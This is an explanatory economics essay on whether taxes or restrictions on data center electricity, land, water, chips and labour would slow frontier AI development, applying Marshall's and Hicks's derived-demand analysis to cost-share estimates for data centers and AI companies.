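# Can taxing or restricting cheap inputs slow frontier AI development?

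## The inputs of frontier AI and the ways to tax or restrict them

Developing frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, depends on chips, electricity, land, water and the labour of several kinds of people. Governments have long taxed or rationed such inputs in other industries, and American legislators now propose to do the same for AI. Virginia's lawmakers agreed in June 2026 to tax the power that data centers use, as Aton reported in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (2026). Other politicians want to stop data center construction altogether. Whether such measures would slow AI development is largely a question of economics, but answering it requires some knowledge of how companies build the models.

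### How companies build and serve a frontier model

Most frontier models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To train one, a company runs a vast amount of text through it and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its output. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that training a recent frontier model takes about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, training would take about 400 million years. Companies finish in a reasonable time by using hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), at once.

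Much of the work of developing a model comes before this final training run. Researchers run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6 percent of it on the final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. These estimates have wide margins of error. They also measure dollars rather than calculations, and the shares could differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Still, all three companies spent most of the money on work other than final runs, so a shortage of computing power would limit experiments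 as well as final runs.

Once the model exists, the company runs it for its users, which is called inference. A short question to a free chatbot takes around 0.6 watt-hours by Ostrovsky's figures, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. But ChatGPT alone has roughly a billion users, and AI agents working through long tasks use far more energy per request. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

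Experiments, training and inference all use computing power, usually called compute, from chips in data centers. A company short of compute has some choice about which activity to cut. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a tax on data centers would affect them mainly through the rent they pay.

### Chips, energy, land, water and labour

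Chips perform the calculations, and their number and quality determine how much compute a company has. Electricity runs the chips and the equipment that cools them. Epoch AI reports that the power capacity available to OpenAI grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Land holds the buildings and substations. Water carries heat away. In a modern data center, a liquid coolant absorbs heat from the server racks and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

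The effect of a tax on "AI labour" depends on whose labour is taxed, because the term covers people who do very different work. Researchers and engineers design the models and decide which experiments to run. Builders, many of them electricians, construct the data centers and connect them to power. Operators run the finished data centers, which need few staff for the size of the investment. A shortage of electricians would delay new data centers without affecting existing ones or their users. If researchers were scarce instead, construction could stay on schedule, but ideas for new models would come more slowly.

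### Taxes, restrictions and elasticity

A tax raises the price of an input but lets buyers choose how much to buy, while a restriction caps or delays the quantity they can get, however much they would pay.

Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed an excise tax of one cent on each kilowatt-hour that data centers consume, Thomson Reuters reports. Epoch AI's model of the cost of owning and running a large data center uses an average electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the tax would raise the price of power by about 12 percent. A company that values the power highly enough would pay the tax and carry on. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) note a standard objection to corrective taxes, that firms may treat them as a fee for continuing, but see this as an advantage where an outright ban would go too far.

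The effect of a tax depends on what exactly the government taxes. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on electricity use encourages companies to save power, whereas a tax on reserved capacity encourages them to keep their demand steady and predictable. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible taxes on data centers' electricity, water, property and emissions, along with taxes on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on chips. Some of the options would end existing tax breaks. Most American states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and repealing that exemption would raise the equipment's price just as a new tax would.

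The best-known proposed restriction is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), the bill would pause work on AI data centers with peak loads above 20 megawatts until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. New York's milder version is a pause of up to one year in state environmental permits for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. A company could not avoid either measure by paying extra, though it might build somewhere else.

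A government that sets a tax knows how much it has added to the price, but it must estimate how much less companies will buy. Economists do this using an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. If every café in a town raises the price of coffee by 10 percent and together they sell 3 percent fewer cups, the price elasticity of demand for coffee in that town is −0.3. Buyers respond more to a price increase when they have alternatives. If only one café raised its price by 10 percent, its customers could go to another café, and its sales might fall by 20 percent, an elasticity of −2.

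If data centers' use of electricity had an elasticity of −0.3 (a number chosen only for illustration), a 12 percent rise in price would cut it by 3.6 percent. AI companies' computing would not necessarily fall by as much, because they could buy more efficient chips or better cooling. Faivre and Cen expect that taxes on water and energy may make data centers more economical without changing their number.

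### What "slowing AI" can mean

Slowing AI can mean that companies build less compute, that new capabilities arrive later, or that the public uses existing models less. A policy can cause one of these without the others, so each effect needs its own argument.

Each policy's effect is measured against what would have happened without it. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A policy that held such growth to a doubling would severely slow the buildup of compute, even though the stock would still grow.

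A smaller world supply of compute would not necessarily delay frontier capabilities. The same analysis puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta at probably less than half of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Likely users of the rest include smaller model developers, systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and work in biology and robotics. If the total supply shrank, the frontier laboratories could try to outbid these users or move chips from inference to research. Even a laboratory whose compute stopped growing could keep training new models with what it had, helped by software improvements that steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Compute still matters, and Epoch AI also calls its growth the main physical trend behind frontier progress, but the size of the delay in capabilities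 is likely to differ, perhaps greatly, from the size of the loss of compute.

Use of existing models can also fall without slowing the development of new ones. A company that raised its prices and gave the freed chips to its researchers would have fewer users this year but might release its next model on time or early. Over a longer period, use and development are harder to separate because revenue from users helps pay for later research.

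### Who wants such measures, and why

Concern about household electricity bills is probably the broadest source of support for taxing or restricting AI's inputs. Fortune (2026) found that politicians from President Trump to local lawmakers agree that technology companies should pay for the power AI requires, but there is little agreement on how. The House has since passed a bill meant to shield households from these costs, but a Senate Democrat blocked it as too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

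The evidence on whether data centers raise electricity bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower average retail prices. He also cites an independent market monitor's finding that data centers contributed up to a quarter of a 76 percent rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. Even if data centers do raise bills, regulators can address this without restricting AI by charging them for the infrastructure they make necessary. Ohio's regulators already require large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to twelve years, even if they use less.

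Local environmental complaints are similar in this respect. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked near a data center after xAI installed gas turbines to power it. Residents there have a strong case for pollution controls, which would raise the cost of a data center without forbidding it. Climate change is another reason to tax data centers. Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* proposes a carbon tax, although its author considers AI economically valuable and most of the objections to data centers overblown.

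Other advocates want these taxes to raise revenue. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable; a tax on what they buy could apply before they make a profit. He also warns that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, a base that would shrink if AI replaced workers. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) calls for ending several tax breaks and introducing a tax on data center operators' gross receipts, at a low single-digit rate. The staff state that their proposals "will not end data center development." Senator Ron Wyden published the draft legislation in October, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents the tax as a way to fund help for workers, a purpose it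 would serve best if companies keep building.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want their bill to slow AI so that democratic institutions can catch up, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A draft of the bill quotes the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Not all of their allies share this motive. When a group of House Democrats took up the call for a moratorium in November 2026, Representative Chellie Pingree spoke of energy prices, the grid, and dirty air and water, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Cheaper power and cleaner turbines might satisfy supporters who share her concerns, but would not satisfy those who fear that humanity will lose control of advanced AI.

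What counts as a good tax also depends on its aim. A tax meant to raise revenue works best when buyers hardly respond to the higher price, while one meant to reduce AI works best when they respond strongly. Albrecht makes nearly this point in criticizing the idea in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, where he argues that a compute tax is among the worst taxes available by the ordinary standards of public finance, though it might make sense for people who simply want less AI.

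### Small bills and indispensable inputs

Electricity and land are appealing targets for someone who wants to slow AI, because a data center is hard to hide and hard to move once built. Utilities already measure the power and water data centers use, and local authorities already decide what people may build on each plot.

These inputs make up a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a frontier data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computer hardware. Ostrovsky infers that operators who are willing to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. On this view, even a fairly heavy tax on electricity would raise some revenue but change little else.

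No chip runs without power, however little the power costs. Delays in connecting data centers to the grid have held AI companies back even though they had plenty of money to spend. But the companies have found ways around the delays, usually by burning natural gas on site. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center into operation in 122 days this way.

The two sides are partly arguing about different policies. AI companies spend relatively little on electricity, which is a reason to doubt that a modest tax on it would do much, but we can infer very little from this about a company that cannot get electricity at any price. In that case, it matters a great deal that electricity is indispensable, provided the company has no other source. It hardly matters if the price rises by 12 percent. Most of the measures that legislators have proposed fall between these extremes, and their effect depends on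 how far companies' demand for power or land follows from their customers' demand for AI.

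## How demand for an input depends on demand for the product

An AI company buys electricity because customers want what its data centers produce, or because it expects them to want it later. Economists call this derived demand. Much of the classic work on it concerns how many fewer workers employers will hire from a group whose wages rise. The question is the same when a tax makes an input more expensive, except that the government collects the increase.

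### Plasterers, tailors and steel smelters

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the economist Alfred Marshall explained derived demand by imagining a strike by plasterers. He assumed that buyers still want houses as much as before and that all other labor and materials are available on the same terms. The most that builders can then pay for plastering is the price of a house minus the cost of everything else in it.

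This remainder can become large. Suppose a house sells for £1,000, of which £50 goes to the plasterers. The strike cuts the number of new houses by 10 percent, and buyers bid the price of the rest up to £1,100. Everything except the plastering still costs £950, so builders can offer the plasterers up to £150, three times their old pay.

Marshall gave four conditions under which a shortage of an input can raise its price this steeply:

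1. Producers have no good substitute for the input at a moderate price.
2. Demand for the product is inelastic, so that buyers will pay much more rather than go without it.
3. The input accounts for only a small part of the product's cost. Even a 50 percent rise in plasterers' wages would add very little to the cost of a house.
4. Suppliers of the other inputs will accept much lower prices when producers need less from them. Bricklayers who cannot find other work may settle for lower wages, which leaves more money for the plasterers.

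Under the same conditions, a rise in the input's price will only slightly reduce the quantity that producers buy. In the invented example, a tax that tripled the cost of plastering would cut building by 10 percent. A more ordinary tax of 10 percent would add £5 to the cost of a house and cut building by about half a percent. But a law that removed 10 percent of the plasterers would cut building by 10 percent, however little they earned, as long as every house needed the same amount of plastering. Limiting the number of plasterers would therefore be a much more effective way to reduce building than taxing them at any usual rate.

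Proportions are rarely this rigid. Marshall pointed out that builders might avoid plaster or hire people from outside the trade to do a tolerable job. Buyers might also settle for houses with less plaster work, just as brewers can make ale with fewer hops. An AI company facing more expensive compute could offer smaller models or shorter answers, keeping as many users as before but giving each a somewhat worse product.

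Hubert Henderson, in *Supply and Demand*, called the advantage of a small cost share "the importance of being unimportant". Tailors spend so little on sewing cotton that no ordinary change in its price would make it worth working out how to use less. He also compared British coal miners with steel smelters. Miners' wages made up much of the cost of coal, and British coal faced foreign competition, so a large pay rise would soon reduce sales and the miners would lose their gains. Steel smelters, whose wages were a tiny part of the cost of steel, hardly ever went on strike, yet they usually did better for themselves than the miners.

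A tax on smelters' wages would therefore have done little to reduce steel output. The argument about sewing cotton applies less well to data centers, because even a small share of a very large budget can be worth an engineer's time to reduce. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's cost model, a data center drawing one gigawatt all year would spend about $730 million on power.

### Hicks's formula

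John Hicks (1932), in *The Theory of Wages*, turned the four conditions into a formula. Let s be the input's share of total cost and η (eta) the price elasticity of demand for the product. Let σ (sigma) be the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which producers reduce their use of the input relative to other inputs when its relative price rises by one percent. It is zero if they must use inputs in fixed proportions. Demand elasticities appear here as positive numbers, without their minus signs. If producers can buy any quantity of the other inputs at an unchanged price, the elasticity of demand for the input is

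(1 − s)σ + sη

The term (1 − s)σ measures substitution, and sη measures the change in the scale of production.

To derive the substitution part, suppose the price of the input rises by 1 percent and producers keep output constant. Let a be the percentage change in their use of the input and b the percentage change in their use of everything else. The definition of σ gives a − b = −σ. Competitive firms pay each input according to what its last unit adds to production, so a 1 percent change in the input changes output by s percent, and a 1 percent change in all other inputs changes it by 1 − s percent. Constant output therefore requires sa + (1 − s)b = 0. Solving the two equations gives a = −(1 − s)σ and b = sσ.

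For the scale part, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's unit cost by s percent. Competing firms raise their prices by s percent, and customers buy sη percent less. If production has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output, the firms then need sη percent less of every input, including the taxed one.

Angrist (2017), in *Notes on Labor Demand*, derives the same result from the cost function. If a unit of the product costs c(w) to make when the input's price is w, each unit uses c′(w) of the input, the slope of that function. The industry's total use of the input is then D(c(w)) × c′(w), where D is the number of units customers buy. A higher w lowers both the amount of the input used per unit (substitution) and the number of units sold (the scale effect).

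Hicks's full formula also includes e, the elasticity of supply of the other inputs:

[σ(η + e) + se(η − σ)] / [η + e − s(η − σ)]

When e is very large, this expression reduces to the short version above. When e and σ are both zero, the expression is zero, and a tax on the input changes no quantities. Sellers of the other inputs absorb the tax by cutting their prices, as the idle bricklayers do in Marshall's example. Something similar could happen with AI chips while their supply is fixed.

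### When a small share makes demand more elastic

The short formula can also be written as σ + s(η − σ), which shows an exception to the rule about cost shares. A small share makes demand for an input less elastic if η is greater than σ, as Marshall thought, but more elastic if σ is greater than η. Hicks concluded that a small share is an advantage "only when the consumer can substitute more easily than the entrepreneur."

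Economists have had trouble explaining why. *The Importance of Being Unimportant* (Peirson, 1988) tried to explain the correction simply and clear up what it called a very confused debate. Two decades later, when graduate students asked Saul Hoffman for an explanation, he had none, despite having taught labour economics for nearly thirty years. His resulting paper, *Revisiting Marshall's Third Law* (Hoffman, 2008), found that the usual textbook account describes a different situation. It also notes that the economist Martin Bronfenbrenner had already shown Hicks's own explanation to be wrong.

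The equations for a and b suggest why the exception holds. Hoffman compares an industry in which labour accounts for 80 percent of production with one in which it accounts for 20 percent, both with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If wages rise by 10 percent and both industries keep their output constant, the ratio of labour to capital must fall by about 10 percent in each. In the industry that uses little labour, employers cut labour by 8 percent and add 2 percent more capital. In the labour-heavy industry, they cut labour by only 2 percent and add 8 percent more capital. Where labour accounts for most of production, replacing even a small percentage of it takes a large percentage increase in the small stock of capital, so most of the change in the ratio comes from the added capital.

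This exception matters to a government that wants data centers to use less water or power, but not to one that wants less AI, because the fall in output depends only on sη, which always shrinks as s shrinks.

Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, corrected Hicks's formula. Hicks treated the input's cost share, s, as a constant, but a change in the input's price generally changes its share too, unless σ equals 1. Chirinko and Mallick replaced s with an expression that depends on σ and relative prices. That expression is the input's cost share at those prices, so putting the current measured share into the old formula gives the same answer for a small price change.

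The correction matters when we compare technologies with different values of σ. Easier substitution also changes the cost share, and Chirinko and Mallick show that this can make demand for the input less elastic, contrary to the rule about substitutes. Pemberton (1989), in *Marshall's Rules for Derived Demand*, had already objected that the rules give wrong answers for a range of values once cost shares can vary. A large tax on one of AI's inputs will therefore make an estimate based on today's cost share out of date.

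### Using less of an input and producing less AI

Albrecht opposes a compute tax but agrees with its supporters that "when you tax something, you get less of it." When the government taxes an input, the "something" is that input. A tax on electricity will probably reduce how much electricity data centers use, but it reduces computing only through the output effect, sη.

Suppose, for illustration, that s = 0.07, σ = 0.1 and η = 1.1. The substitution part is 0.93 × 0.1 = 0.093 and the scale part is 0.07 × 1.1 = 0.077, which total 0.17. If the input's price rises 10 percent, producers use about 1.7 percent less of it, but their output falls by only about 0.8 percent. The other rows of the table change one of the three numbers at a time.

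| Illustrative case, input 10 percent dearer | s | σ | η | Fall in use of the input | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.07 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Easier substitution | 0.07 | 1 | 1.1 | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| Larger cost share | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Customers respond less to price | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1% | 0.2% |

With easier substitution, use of the input falls six times as much as before, but output falls exactly as much as before. The additional electricity savings would help the grid but would not slow AI any further. We therefore cannot judge whether an electricity tax has slowed AI from data centers' electricity use. We need a direct measure of computing, such as the number of chips in operation.

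When an input's price changes only slightly, ease of substitution has almost no influence on output, because producers were already using the cheapest mix of inputs they could find and a slight change in the mix saves them almost nothing. Substitution does protect output when the price change is large. Suppose the price of an input with a 7 percent share of costs doubles. Unit cost rises by 7 percent if σ is zero and by 5 percent if σ is 1, and output falls by about the same percentage in each case.

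When substitution is impossible, each further doubling of the input's price raises unit cost by a larger percentage. After the first doubling, the input makes up about 13 percent of unit cost, so a second doubling would raise unit cost by about 13 percent, nearly twice as much as the first did. An input that is a minor expense at today's price may not remain one under a very heavy tax.

The calculation also depends on what we regard as the product. Electricity is an input to compute, and compute, researchers and data are inputs to AI models and services. Suppose, again for illustration, that electricity is 7 percent of the cost of compute and compute is half the cost of AI. If the price of electricity rises 10 percent, compute costs 0.7 percent more, but AI costs only 0.35 percent more. With an η of 1.1 for AI, its output falls by about 0.4 percent. The effect shrinks at each stage because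 electricity makes up a smaller share of the total cost.

A tax on compute would apply one stage later and affect a much larger share of the cost of AI. Its supporters and critics largely agree that it would have an output effect, and they disagree mostly about whether the result would be good. The economist Simon Johnson, whom Albrecht quotes, calls it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation." ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) objects that it would make AI more expensive to deploy and discourage its adoption, especially by smaller firms.

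ITIF also objects that an American tax would push investment abroad. Customers respond more strongly to the price of American compute than to the price of compute everywhere, because they can switch from American to foreign compute. The British coal miners had the same problem. A national tax can therefore have a large output effect at home and a much smaller one worldwide, so anyone who uses the formula has to choose either a national or a global η.

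### Where AI departs from the formula

The formula is accurate for small price changes. Marshall warned that ordinary demand curves are useful only close to the existing equilibrium, and that this applies even more strongly to derived demand. Salinas's proposed tax would raise the price of power by 12 percent, which is probably small enough for the formula to be accurate. With the starting values in the table, that increase would reduce output by about 0.9 percent. A construction moratorium, or a tax that multiplies the price of power several times over, is clearly not a small change.

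Hicks observed that firms often wait to change their methods until their existing equipment needs replacing, so the full effect of a price change takes time to appear. If the price of water rises, a data center's owner will probably keep the existing cooling system but might choose a different one for the next building. The appropriate σ is therefore likely to be lower for a single year than for a decade.

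A handful of companies develop the leading AI models, and they have few cloud providers, so frontier AI does not fit a model of competition among many sellers. A seller with market power charges more than its costs, so its price may not rise by the same amount when those costs rise. In the simplest textbook case, a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve raises its price by half of a tax on each unit, but with some other demand curves it raises its price by more than the tax. Market power therefore makes the output effect harder to predict, but not consistently smaller. The effect is even harder to predict for companies that lose money in the hope of future profits, because their current prices may have little to do with their current costs.

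The assumption of constant returns fails more seriously, at least for the models themselves. The International Monetary Fund working paper *AI and Energy Demand* (2025) divides the cost of a large language model into a large fixed cost for training and variable costs for responding to users. A company can double its number of users without training the model again, so it can double its output without doubling all of its inputs. Hicks knew that his exact results depended on constant returns, but he doubted that departures from them would matter much. He was writing about industries in general, though, and few of them can serve a billion customers with a product they make only once.

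As a result, a tax affects training and inference differently. The formula fits inference reasonably well, because the tax makes each answer more expensive, the company charges more or offers less, and people use the model less. A tax on training leaves the cost of an additional answer unchanged, so a company that had already set the most profitable price would have no reason to raise it. But the tax can change the company's decision to train its next model. If the company expects that model to earn far more than it costs, it will pay the tax and train the model as planned, but if the project was only just worthwhile, it may make the model smaller or abandon it. We cannot use the formula to predict which will happen, because that depends on how much profit the company expects from the particular model.

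Data centers come closer to constant returns. A company that wants twice as much compute can build a second data center much like the first, if it can get the chips, the site and the power. The formula is therefore a better guide to how much compute companies will build than to when the next frontier model will appear.

The formula also works only when buyers can get as much of the input as they want at the going price, which is often not true of grid power. A company waiting for a connection would pay more than the official price for power it could have today. A tax smaller than that extra amount does not reduce how much power the company uses. The formula would then predict a small fall in computing when there might be none.

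## Cost share: how much of the bill each input makes up

When a company can buy all it wants of an input, a tax on that input raises the cost of computing by roughly the percentage increase in the input's price times its cost share. The cost share depends on what we count as the total, because most of the money in AI goes on equipment that lasts for years, and a data center is only part of what an AI company pays for.

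### A one-gigawatt data center

Epoch AI modelled a typical American data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment. In the model, a large cloud company owns the site, fills it with one kind of Nvidia server and takes all its power from the grid. Owning and running the site costs about $8.5 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the owner spends about $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year on operations, and servers account for 60 percent of the total cost.

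Under the model's assumptions, the computing equipment draws an average of 71 percent of its one-gigawatt capacity, and cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to that. The site therefore uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $590 million at 8.34 cents each. This leaves about $0.3 billion of the operating budget for maintenance, staff, land, water and taxes.

| Part of the annual cost (from rounded figures) | $ billion | Share |
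|---|---|---|
| Servers | 5.1 | 60% |
| Networking, building, substations and cabling | 2.5 | 29% |
| Energy | 0.59 | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, land, water and taxes | 0.3 | 4% |

Taxes are low partly because governments have chosen to give data centers tax breaks. Epoch AI assumes the owner pays no sales tax, since most states exempt data center equipment, and allows for the property tax reductions that many large data centers receive.

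To compare a $38 billion purchase with a yearly power bill, Epoch AI turns the purchase into a yearly cost. It multiplies the price by a capital recovery factor, which is the level yearly payment, per dollar spent, that would repay the purchase over its life and give investors the return they require. For equipment that lasts n years and a required return of r, the factor is

r / [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ]

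Epoch AI multiplies the upfront cost of servers and networking by 0.24 to get their annual cost, so each $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year. The factor for buildings is 0.13 because they last longer. Land does not wear out, so its annual cost is only the return the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

Energy's share of the bill depends heavily on how long the chips last. At a 6.4 percent return, the factor that converts purchase price into annual cost is 0.38 for servers that last three years, 0.24 for five years and 0.18 for seven. In Epoch AI's model, a three-year life for the computing equipment raises the annual total to about $13 billion, and a seven-year life lowers it to about $7 billion. The power bill is the same in both cases, so energy's share is 4.5 percent with the shorter life and 8.4 percent with the longer one.

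Most large cloud companies now spread the cost of their servers over six years, according to theCUBE Research's *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat*, but this is an accounting choice, and companies may replace them sooner. The price of the equipment is also uncertain. Epoch AI's other estimate of capital cost, $44 billion per gigawatt, would put energy's share slightly below 7 percent. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, but energy stays below a tenth of the cost under all of these assumptions.

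### What AI companies spend

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their bill includes the cloud provider's profit. In one reading of a contract for Google's AI chips, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) puts the rent at about $12 billion a year, for roughly five years, for 1.2 gigawatts of total power. Epoch AI's modelled site would draw nearly that much at its peak. On this reading, electricity makes up about 5 percent of the rent.

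AI companies also pay researchers, engineers and salespeople. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to compute for research and development, $2.7 billion to compute for serving customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Compute was therefore 70 percent of the total. The same calculation gives 57 percent for MiniMax and 62 percent for Z.ai, the two Chinese companies, based on documents they published before going public. If electricity is 5 to 7 percent of the cost of compute, it was between 3.5 and 5 percent of Anthropic's spending.

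These companies spend more on labor than on electricity. Staff accounted for 15 percent of MiniMax's costs and 23 percent of Z.ai's. The share at Anthropic is unknown but cannot exceed 30 percent. A 10 percent payroll tax would raise total costs by 1.5 percent at MiniMax, 2.3 percent at Z.ai and at most 3 percent at Anthropic. Nearly all of that tax would fall on the wages of people who develop and sell models. Data centers employ so few people that taxing their wages would add almost nothing to the cost of compute.

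These shares can change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about as much as it spent on everything in 2025. Unless its other costs grew just as fast, compute now makes up more than 70 percent of its spending.

Compute's share of the cost of a particular model is harder to determine. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use (quoted in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The same chip might run an experiment in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. A tax on its electricity would cost the same per kilowatt-hour for both uses.

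In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost breakdown of four older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They counted experiments, final training runs and the pay of research staff. Hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the cost, staff 29 to 49 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. Much of the staff's pay came as company shares, whose value is hard to estimate. The full paper, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), also gives a breakdown without the shares, which lowers the staff's portion to between 19 and 33 percent and barely changes energy's.

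The paper separately calculates the cost of final training runs, excluding staff. Across a larger group of models, AI chips made up 44 percent of that cost on average, other server parts 29 percent, the connections between servers 17 percent and energy about 10 percent. Both this energy figure and the 2 percent are accurate, so someone could make electricity look important or trivial by choosing between them.

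The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, by the same paper's estimate, but the final training run used up only about $40 million worth of hardware and energy. The company could keep using the hardware afterwards. A tax on chip purchases would therefore require far more cash upfront than the cost of one training run suggests, which could be a problem for a company that has trouble raising money.

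### How large a tax would have to be

Suppose a government wants to raise the annual cost of Epoch AI's data center by 10 percent, or $850 million, and the owner changes nothing in response. The data center uses 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a tax on electricity would have to be 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, raising the price of power from 8.34 cents to more than 20 cents. A 17 percent tax on servers, which cost $5.1 billion a year, would add about the same amount.

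Neither tax would raise an AI company's total costs by as much as 10 percent. If the cloud provider added the full $850 million to a rent of $12 billion, the rent would rise by 7 percent. That would raise total costs by 5 percent for a company that spends 70 percent of its budget on compute.

Taxes on land and water would have to be absurdly high to do the same. Epoch AI's model has maintenance, staff, land, water and taxes costing about $0.3 billion between them, so a tax on all of these at once would need a rate of about 280 percent. A tax on any one of them would need a higher rate still. Some round numbers, chosen for illustration, give an idea of how much higher:

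- **Water.** If the site used half a litre of water for each kilowatt-hour of computing, at $2 per thousand litres, its water would cost about $6 million a year. The tax would have to be about $270 per thousand litres, well over a hundred times the original price.
- **Land.** A site of 1,000 acres at $250,000 per acre would cost $250 million. With a required return of 8 percent, that is $20 million a year. The tax would have to be $850,000 per acre, every year, which is more than three times what the land cost to buy.

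A property tax can raise much more than this if it covers the buildings and servers as well as the land, but then it mainly taxes the buildings and servers. The same is true of ending the exemptions from sales tax. A 6 percent sales tax on servers would add about $300 million a year, or 3.6 percent, to the cost of the modelled data center. The one-cent tax on electricity that Representative Salinas has proposed would add $71 million, or 0.8 percent. A state legislature could therefore raise the cost of AI more by repealing a sales tax exemption for servers than Congress would by passing the electricity tax.

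Power prices have already risen by amounts comparable to some of these taxes. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, holds auctions that set how much power plants earn for being available when needed. theCUBE Research reports that the price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 and $325 for 2028/29, eleven times as much. If Epoch AI's data center had to pay for its full peak demand of 1,140 megawatts, the increase would add $123 million a year, which would raise its total cost by only 1.4 percent.

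Electricity prices can differ between countries by more than the 12-cent tax. Ireland's published rate for businesses is 21 cents per kilowatt-hour higher than Finland's. At those rates, theCUBE Research calculates, power for one rack of Nvidia's servers costs about $116,000 a year in Finland and $397,000 in Ireland. The rack itself costs about $780,000 a year, so energy is 13 percent of the combined cost in Finland and 34 percent in Ireland. (Both shares are higher than Epoch AI's 7 percent partly because they leave out the building and assume that the servers always run at full power.) Yet theCUBE Research names Dublin as a place where companies may be unable to get grid power in time at any price. Expensive power has evidently not ended demand for connections there, but this is weak evidence about how large data centers would respond to a tax, because they negotiate rates lower than the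 published ones.

### The IMF's electricity tax

In *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging and Tax Policy* (2024), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) suggested taxing the electricity used by data centers and cryptocurrency miners to reduce emissions, as a substitute for a worldwide carbon price. The rate for data centers would be 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 5.2 cents if the tax also covered the harm air pollution does to people nearby. The IMF estimated that the tax could raise as much as $18 billion a year.

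| Tax on electricity | Rise in the price of power | Cost to the modelled data center per year | Rise in its total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas: 1 cent per kWh | 12% | $71 million | 0.8% |
| IMF, climate only: 3.2 cents | 38% | $227 million | 2.7% |
| IMF, with air pollution: 5.2 cents | 62% | $369 million | 4.3% |
| Tax that adds a tenth to total cost: 12 cents | 144% | $850 million | 10% |

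The IMF's higher rate would be among the heaviest electricity taxes seriously proposed for data centers, as far as I know, and it would raise the cost of computing by less than 5 percent. That increase can still matter for a project that was barely worthwhile, but it is small compared with other things that affect a data center's finances, such as delays. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. A data center of that size would have to pay the IMF's lower rate for about 22 years before the tax cost it that much.

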